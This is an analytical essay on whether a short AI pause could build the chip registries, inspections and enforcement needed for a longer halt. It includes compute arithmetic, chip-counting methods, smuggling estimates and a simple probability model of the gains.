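# Short AI pauses as a way to build the means of verifying and enforcing a longer halt

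## What a short AI pause would stop, and what keeping it requires

A short AI pause is an agreed stop to specified kinds of artificial intelligence development that lasts from a few weeks to about a year. The parties fix its end date before it begins. The best-known request for one is the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and thousands of signatories asked AI companies to stop for six months. Supporters have usually wanted time for safety research. Some now want a pause mainly to produce a count of AI chips, working inspections, tested penalties and a record of kept promises, which might make a later and much longer halt enforceable. Whether a few months could produce those things depends first on how companies build AI and how much of that work outsiders can see.

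### Models, chips and data centres

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write text and software, analyse images or operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Developers create such a model by feeding examples to a large network of simple connected units, while a training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection, its "weight", until the output improves. They do not write out the rules the model follows. The finished model is essentially a very large file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

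Training and running a model both take compute, which means both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Those calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training takes so many that the totals are written as powers of ten (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the field's standard for comparison, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, as of mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50,000 times as much. At the same rate per chip, a run of that size would take sixteen H100s more than nine centuries and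 100,000 of them about eight weeks.

Real training runs are much like the second case. Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then refines the model for particular uses with less compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

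Training works best on chips that are close together, because they all work on one set of weights and must constantly exchange corrections to it. This requires very fast links, which are easiest to provide inside a single data centre (a building or campus of networked servers). Inference is easier to spread out, since separate copies of a model can serve separate users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a pause might use this difference. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another, but only a slow connection to the outside, could still answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run.

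A pause that banned only big pre-training runs would still allow other ways of advancing AI. Bengio and colleagues report that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when models run, and that developers have become better at spreading training over several sites.

A short pause would also leave most of the world's AI chips running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. Roughly half went to research and development and half to serving users. In 2024, the last year for which Epoch AI made the estimate, most of the research half went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI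 compute. Hospitals, banks and ordinary users would keep the AI services they have, which makes a pause less disruptive. But compliance would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to pick out the forbidden work from a great deal of permitted work on identical chips.

### Pause, halt and pacing

People use the word "pause" for several different policies. A long halt stops the same kind of development as a short pause, but for years, or until stated safety conditions are met. For example, the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and would monitor runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,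 who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

*Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who mostly thought AI was dangerous, records that the participants could not agree on what a pause was. Many of them had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for simply pausing for six months. Some wanted a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and last no longer than the leading developers' head start over their rivals. Some supported a "regulatory" pause, which would last until governments had set up an agency to license new models, and some supported a total stop. A surgical pause counts as a short pause only if the head start is about a year or less. The regulatory pause and the total stop are long halts because neither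 has an end date.

One complaint in that debate was that a six-month ban on big training runs might expire without preventing any, since most participants thought AI companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next one anyway. This complaint applies to a pause that covers only final training runs, but much less to one that also covers the experiments leading up to them, which go on every day.

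Pause policies also differ in who takes part. A single company or country can pause without anyone else's consent, but it gives up its own lead and its rivals need not follow. In an industry-wide pause, competing companies stop together, though Amodei warns that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and will need government support. An international pause binds states, which then have to bind the companies on their territory. Only a few states matter most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two would cover roughly four fifths of it, though the remaining fifth is still a very large number of chips.

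In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a global pause if it included China and others could verify it. He may doubt that this condition can be met, but it depends on verification, which a short pause is supposed to advance.

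### Verification and enforcement

Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what the parties do to deter a breach, or to stop and reverse one they have found. On a motorway, speed cameras are verification and fines are enforcement. Neither is much use alone, and a country can be good at only one of them. In the economic model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement to pause frontier AI needs countries that choose to join, monitoring that they can afford, and responses to cheating that they find credible.

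Research on the subject focuses heavily on detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues the measures in eight proposals for international control of AI, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection, and examines how well they would work. It leaves open how to respond once a violation is detected, and what would make that response a deterrent.

Capacity here means the records, equipment, trained staff, legal powers and procedures that verification and enforcement need. Building verification capacity would normally begin with declarations, in which each party states what chips, sites and activities it has, for others to check. The parties could use these declarations to build a chip registry, a record of who holds which AI chips and where. The main constraint on enforcement is breakout time, which is how long a party that starts cheating would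 need to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. If breakout takes three months, a penalty that takes a year to agree comes too late to stop it.

Not much of this capacity is ready for use. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research and development first. As a substitute, they suggested that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras, if governments let them in. Because this access depends on a political decision rather than new technology, a pause agreement could include it from its first day.

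### What a pause might cover

An agreement would have to name the activities that stop. Four come up most often, and some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

A ban on releasing new models would be the easiest restriction to check, because releases are public, but it would also stop the least. A company could still train new models and use them internally. The pause also could not undo earlier releases of "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

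**Chip production.** Production of advanced AI chips is highly visible because so few firms are capable of it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Stopping production would leave existing chips running, so on its own it would hardly interrupt frontier development for the first several months. The case for including it is that compute would otherwise keep growing during the pause. Gan shows that this growth would let a party that secretly resumes work reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond.

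**New large training runs.** Outsiders can usually see the building where a large run would take place, but not whether one is happening. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Detection gets much harder below that size. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell from power use alone what kind of work the chips are doing if a government were trying to hide it.

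A ban of this kind also needs a compute threshold, and proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with an outright limit on training: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest limit would have permitted every training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, including the largest, Grok 4, although both proposals that use it would also require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower limits may be more suitable. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cited a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply points out that this covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Even so, several companies could release better models during a pause with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

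**AI-run AI research** is work in which AI systems write the code, design the experiments and test the ideas that go into the next generation of models. It is the least visible of the four because it happens inside companies, on the same chips as their other work. Bengio and colleagues note how little outsiders know about the AI systems companies use internally. An evaluator with an employee's access could see much more of this research than a satellite can.

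AI-run research is also the activity that worries many people in the industry most. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automating AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control them. A pause that covered only what is easy to observe would miss this danger. Covering AI-run research would require giving outsiders extensive access to companies that guard their methods closely, and to countries that may regard those methods as state secrets.

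### The position in December 2026

No general AI pause is in force. In September the four largest AI developers publicly endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No international body has the power to inspect AI data centres.

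## The argument that a short pause pays for itself in capacity

The argument that a short pause would supply the missing capacity has five premises.

1. A long halt to frontier AI development may turn out to be necessary.
2. Nobody could enforce one today.
3. A short pause would force the parties to build the missing capacity and to use it.
4. The capacity would outlast the pause.
5. The will to use it would outlast the pause too.

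If all five are true, a short pause makes an enforced long halt more likely in a world that needs one. The claim that the pause "pays for itself" is stronger, because it requires this gain, plus direct benefits such as extra time for safety research, to outweigh direct drawbacks such as months without better AI.

### What the premises require

The case for a short pause needs only a weak form of the first premise, that a long halt might prove necessary. Even an opponent of pausing can grant that. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but says that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rests on a stronger form, since the halt it proposes would last until AI development can go ahead without risks that include human extinction.

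The second premise is also little disputed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) described the compute behind advanced AI as largely unregulated. They proposed a global "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on LessWrong, still described the world's large stock of AI chips as "not yet well-monitored". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that if either Washington or Beijing cannot confirm that the other is honouring a freeze, restraint depends on trust, and the two governments have very little of it.

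The argument depends most on the third premise, particularly on the word "force". A government can put off a chip registry for years if nothing requires one. Once it has told its own companies to stop, it urgently needs to know whether its rivals have stopped too, and it needs to know before the pause ends. Using the verification system also exposes faults that planning misses. Inspectors learn where they are refused access and whether the chips they find match the chips declared.

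The parties would need some verification before they agreed to the pause that is supposed to produce it, but a short pause can work with less verification than a long halt. A party that cheats throughout a six-month pause gains roughly six months on its rivals, whereas one that cheats through five years of a long halt might gain a decisive lead. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) similarly says that six months would not be long enough for other countries to catch up.

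That reassurance is weaker now than it was in 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The faster AI improves, the more a cheat can gain in a given number of months. The parties can therefore tolerate poor verification more easily if the pause is very short, but a very short pause leaves little time to improve verification.

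The fourth premise depends largely on the terms of the agreement. A registry goes out of date as companies buy and move chips, so somebody has to keep updating it after the pause ends. Inspectors may lose their right of entry when the agreement expires, and trained staff find other jobs. The fifth premise depends on politics. A government that can monitor a halt may still not want to call one, perhaps because the first pause went so smoothly that the danger now looks smaller.

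### Who has argued for it

Few people have stated the whole argument. More often, people use one or two of its premises in a case for pausing that rests mainly on other grounds.

The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, for example, proposed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on seven kinds of governance. Three would add to the capacity to verify and enforce a halt: new regulators, a system of auditing and certification, and the tracking of highly capable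 AI systems and large pools of compute. The others, which include watermarking and liability for harm, would do little to help enforce a halt.

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute claimed only that a six-month pause could help channel political will for governance work, and that a public commitment by every lab would encourage transparency and cooperation. It conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it did not argue in the letter that the pause would make a longer one enforceable. Its companion brief, *Policymaking In The Pause*, recommended third-party audits, regulation of access to compute, and capable national AI agencies.

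The labs did not pause. When the six months ended, the Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which listed what had followed the letter. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. Governments did this while development continued, which counts against the view that they move only once the labs have stopped. But hearings and draft laws are still far from the means to verify a halt, such as a count of chips.

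Critics of the letter asked what would be different when the pause ended. *Pause For Thought* gives the sceptical answer that things would stand roughly where they stood before, or somewhat worse. Chips would have improved in the meantime, so AI might advance in one jump instead of gradually (a "compute overhang"), and a country that had not paused would have caught up. Amodei also questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

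Proponents of the capacity argument can answer some of these objections. If the pause left behind a registry and a trained inspectorate, the world would not simply return to where it was before, and inspectors can count chips however capable the models running on them are. But the added capacity would not remove the compute overhang or restore the lost lead. Those are real drawbacks to weigh against whatever the capacity is worth.

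Katja Grace's short post *AI pause* (mid-2026) comes closest to stating the full argument. Grace was answering people who favour a pause but would rather wait. She thinks they imagine a limited stock of "pausing credit" that an early pause would use up. She thinks an early pause would greatly raise the chance of another, because a major obstacle to support for pausing is the belief that it is impossible. She also writes, "Building the machinery to pause makes it much easier to pause again." She expects people who dislike AI but feel powerless over it to become more active once they have seen institutions stop it. These claims amount to the third and fifth premises. Grace does not specify the machinery or explain why it would still exist when a second pause was needed.

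One of her readers doubted that countries are better prepared for a pandemic now than in 2020, given the politics of their Covid measures. Another thought an early pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chances of a later one. A third wanted the infrastructure in place before any pause began. A fourth believed that a pause was already under way, because the US government had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and predicted that it would achieve nothing of value for AI safety. That prediction may have been too pessimistic, but delaying a release does not put inspectors in data centres. The argument's third premise is plausible only for a pause whose terms include building the means of verification and enforcement.

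In another exchange under the same post, one reader argued that the US government could halt the big American labs very quickly if it wanted to and work out the details later. A lasting arrangement with China would take longer, the reader argued, because the two sides would have to agree on how to monitor and verify it. If that is right, the scarce capacity is international verification, and a short pause confined to American companies would mostly give the government practice at something it can already do.

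Supporters of a pause also disagree about timing. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) builds on Grace's post and argues that the temptation to continue will grow as AI becomes more valuable. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Davidson said he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, though he called his view very tentative and thought a world about to pause would be better than the actual one. His choice makes most sense if there will be only one pause. Grace argues that a first pause makes a second more likely, in which case an early pause need not replace a later one.

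### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an early pause for a different reason. Lifland (2026) explains its position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States has a far shorter lead over China, so it probably cannot slow down for long enough without a deal. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

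This pause would have no end date and would last until the negotiations succeeded or clearly failed, so it is not quite a short pause. Its main effect would be to convince Beijing that Washington is serious, and it might make both governments more likely to seek a long halt. But because it would begin before any deal, it would give nobody practice at inspecting Chinese data centres.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that goodwill would be enough. He argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual one. The disagreement is about why China is reluctant to make a deal. If the Chinese leadership mainly suspects that American talk of safety is insincere, a pause that requires real sacrifice from the United States is good evidence against that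 suspicion. If it mainly objects to being behind, a pause helps only by narrowing the gap, which many American officials would want to avoid.

Lifland comes closer to the capacity argument when he discusses smaller measures. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that such a wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also thinks the wait would be good practice for this kind of pacing. In his group's model, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If the direct effect is that small, most of the value of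 such a brief pause would have to come from any lasting capacity it builds.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would make practice at pausing routine. Each time a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, other developers hear of it and stop related work, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a collective agreement, a single auditor for several companies, and a legal duty. It is meant to deal with each dangerous model as it appears, so preparing for a long halt would be a by-product. The voluntary version would leave little capacity behind, but the last two would require an auditor or a regulator that could still be operating years later.

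### A simple model of the gain

The premises concern two probabilities. Let *s* be the chance that governments seek a long halt when they need one, and let *q* be the chance that they can enforce it if they seek it. The chance that governments both seek a needed halt and can enforce it is then *s* × *q*. Leaving aside its direct benefits and drawbacks, a short pause helps only if it raises this product.

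Suppose that without a pause *s* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.20. These are illustrations and not estimates. The product is

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06,

or a 6% chance. Now suppose that the parties keep a short pause to its end date. Inspectors have worked in real data centres and the chip registry exists, so *q* rises to 0.50. Some of the urgency has gone, so *s* slips to 0.25. The product is now

0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125,

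about twice what it was, even though governments have become less likely to act.

Will (*s*) could drop by 60%, from 0.30 to 0.12, before the pause did more harm than good. With capacity (*q*) at 0.50, an *s* of 0.12 brings the product back down to 0.06. In general, the gain is gone once will has shrunk by the same factor by which capacity has grown. Here *q* grows by a factor of 2.5, so *s* can fall to 1/2.5, or 40%, of its old value.

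Because *s* and *q* are multiplied, people who agree that a pause would build capacity can still disagree about pausing. The reader who was 50-50 about Grace's claim was judging the chance of another pause, which is closer to *s* than to *q*. A pause that left *s* unchanged on average would still be worth having if it raised *q*. But if it left no will for another pause, *s* would be zero, and so would the product, however much capacity had been built.

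So far the parties have kept their promise. They may not, and a broken pause could be worse than none: each side would have fresh evidence that the other cheats, and pausing would have a reputation for failure. Suppose that this leaves *s* × *q* at 0.02, for instance because *s* falls to 0.10 and *q* stays at 0.20. Let *r* be the chance that the parties keep the pause. Pausing then beats not pausing when

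0.125*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*) > 0.06.

Collecting the terms gives 0.105*r* > 0.04, so *r* must exceed about 0.38. On these numbers, a pause with a slightly worse than even chance of holding would still be worth trying. But the threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, the no-pause figure stays at 0.06 and the broken-pause figure at 0.02, while the figure for a kept pause varies.

| After a kept pause | *s* | *q* | *s* × *q* | *r* must exceed |
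|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| Will rises, as Grace expects | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.26 |
| Will falls much further | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| Capacity improves only a little | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.73 |

In the last row, the parties pause work but build very little capacity. They would need to be nearly three-quarters sure of keeping the pause, which is difficult for rivals who cannot yet check on each other. The no-pause figure matters just as much, because governments that built the same capacity while development continued would gain less from stopping.

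The first premise enters the model as the probability that the world will need a long halt, which multiplies the gain from pausing. If *r* is 0.7, pausing raises the expected value of *s* × *q* from 0.06 to 0.0935, a gain of about 3.4 percentage points. If there is a one-in-five chance that the world will need a long halt, the pause adds 0.2 × 0.0335 = 0.0067, or roughly one chance in 150, of having a necessary halt that it would otherwise have lacked. People who accept the same *s*, *q* and *r* can still disagree about whether to pause. Someone who expects the lack of a necessary halt to end in catastrophe may find the added chance well worth a few months, while someone who thinks a long halt very unlikely to be necessary will multiply by a smaller number and may find that the direct downsides outweigh the benefit.

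The model leaves out at least two things. It treats will and capacity as separate, but governments may be more willing to seek a halt they know they can enforce, which would favour pausing. It also covers only necessary halts, although the same capacity would work equally well for an unnecessary one. *Pause For Thought* reports Matthew Barnett's worry that a pause may drag on longer than its planners intended. An opponent who shares that worry could accept every number above and still consider the extra capacity dangerous.

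### Where the premises meet the evidence

The later sections test every premise except the first, that a long halt may be necessary. That premise concerns the dangers of AI itself, and the rest of the argument treats it as a possibility.

| Claim | Quantity | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is missing today, and a short pause could supply it (premises 2 and 3) | *q* | Counting and locating AI chips; Inspecting data centres and checking what chips are used for; Detecting a breach in time and responding to it |
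| It takes a pause to force the work (premise 3) | *q* without a pause | Building the same capacity without a pause |
| Capacity outlasts the pause (premise 4) | *q* afterwards | Earlier moratoriums and what they left behind |
| Will outlasts the pause (premise 5) | *s* afterwards | What a kept pause tells rivals about each other; How a successful short pause can breed complacency |
| The parties can keep the pause | *r* | A timetable and terms for a short pause |

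## Counting and locating AI chips

To tell whether a rival has stopped training frontier AI, a government needs to know roughly how many chips the rival has and where they are. Chips are among the easier parts of AI development to count, because they are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a few firms can make them. No single source is good enough to fill a chip registry, so inspectors would combine several and investigate any discrepancies.

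### Declarations and sales records

The count would start with declarations by owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that each country submit a register within 120 days. It would list every group of chips that shares a site or a fast network and has more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Each entry would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

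Declarations from a few companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of it at the end of 2025. But these companies own many kinds of chip, so the parties would have to agree on a unit for counting them. Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The draft agreement bases its unit on 16-bit operations instead, which can give a different total for the same chips.

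Inspectors would then compare the declarations with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors could also check the declarations against production records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. If a designer bought enough memory for a million chips but reported selling only 800,000, inspectors would want to know what happened to the rest.

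Researchers can partly count and locate AI chips without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and media reports to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and later estimates passed 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Finding the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounted for about 15% of them.

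### Balancing the books

A registry can be checked with the same arithmetic that a shop uses for its stock. For any country or company, over any period:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

If inspectors find fewer chips than the equation predicts, the difference is unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that started in 2023 and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Megaspeed is not known to have exported or retired any, so it should still have had at least that many. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be newer models. They may have gone to China, but the gap does not prove that,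 and Epoch AI's range for the amount diverted starts at zero.

Some gaps have innocent explanations, such as bad records or chips in a warehouse or on a ship. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had failed to subtract them from a catch-all category of other owners. This had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. Honest errors can therefore be large, though a registry with serial numbers would make double counting much easier to spot.

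Customs data can be checked across borders, because one country's exports should appear as another's imports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

However, the equation cannot detect undeclared chips, which is a serious weakness. If a country leaves 50,000 chips out of its opening stock and every later count, its books will still balance, so inspectors need another way to find such chips.

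### Finding the chips

Serial numbers help inspectors check the chips that a site has declared. If 1% of a large site's declared chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The check therefore finds a missing chip about 95% of the time. The inspectors have to do the checking themselves, because smugglers have used fake compliance audits, as *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports. Printed labels are easy to copy, so a better test is to have the chip sign a message with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it.

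The time a chip takes to reply can also show roughly where it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns at once. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. A chip in Beijing therefore could not appear to be in Singapore unless somebody had extracted its signing key and put the key in a machine in Singapore.

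Al Ramiah and colleagues propose checking chips' locations after sale, and the Chip Security Act, a US bill that Kozlowskyj describes, would put tracking technology in the chips themselves. Tracking would help more with future chips than with existing ones. Scher and colleagues point out that today's chips would need new firmware (built-in software) before anyone could track them, and that owners could decline to install it. They suggest bundling the firmware with security updates, but doubt that it would withstand tampering by a determined government. A chip with no network connection would not respond to a location check, which might look suspicious but would not reveal where it was.

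Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how sites become harder to recognise below 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 it fits inside a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test, but missed all four smaller ones.

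Electricity records have a similar limit, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. Large sites are easier to detect. A constant load of 10 megawatts is unusual enough to justify a visit, and Scher and colleagues would even inspect aluminium smelters to check that none is a disguised data centre.

### How accurate the count has to be

Suppose that the world has 10 million AI chips and the count misses 1% of them, or 100,000. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The missing chips could then perform

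100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is more than half of what it took to train Grok 4, and about 300 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The missing chips would reach that limit in about seven hours. They would reach the agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models in 42 minutes, and 10²² FLOP, the point at which inspectors would have to approve a run, in about four minutes.

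The example assumes that one party controls all 100,000 chips and has connected them, but the errors in a real count would probably be spread over many owners. A single site of that size would also be easy to notice, because it would draw about 140 megawatts. An H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

Whether a 1% error is tolerable depends on the training limit. The same assumptions give the number of H100s a cheater would need to reach each limit in 90 days.

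| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Share of a stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 3% |

A count that missed 1% of chips would be accurate enough for a 90-day ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because even all the missing chips together could not complete a run that large in 90 days. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the count could miss only about one chip in 30,000, which is hardly realistic.

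Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a measure stops working. They look for it in three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the threshold falls. Finding hidden chips fails first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the example above, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Smaller runs could take place at sites that outsiders would struggle to find even if nobody hid them.

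They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. These figures are rough. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Still, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the breaking point, so it would depend mainly on sales records, whistleblowers and honest domestic authorities. Scher and colleagues accept that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

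The problem gets worse in a long halt. A cheater with a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter as many chips. Training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, which is part of why they would restrict research. A chip count accurate enough for a short pause might be much too rough for the longer halt that the pause was meant to prepare for.

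### What the main proposals would track

A chip registry is widely seen as useful. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production. They don't count the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, as having a location registry, but it does include a global registry of compute supply. It would also require sellers to check who their buyers are, and would record everyone who has held each chip since it left the factory (its "chain of custody").

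*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than the others by proposing to move small groups of chips into monitored data centres. The owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and an unregistered cluster would be a breach whatever its owner was doing with it. The move would also impose much more on universities and small companies than filling in a form would.

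### Chips that a count would miss

Large numbers of chips can disappear from official records through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It combines two methods. One adds up alleged diversions, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each probably sells.

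Both methods depend heavily on guesses about unobserved quantities. The share of diverted chips that investigators detect, for example, could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. In an earlier study, the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through trade and government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

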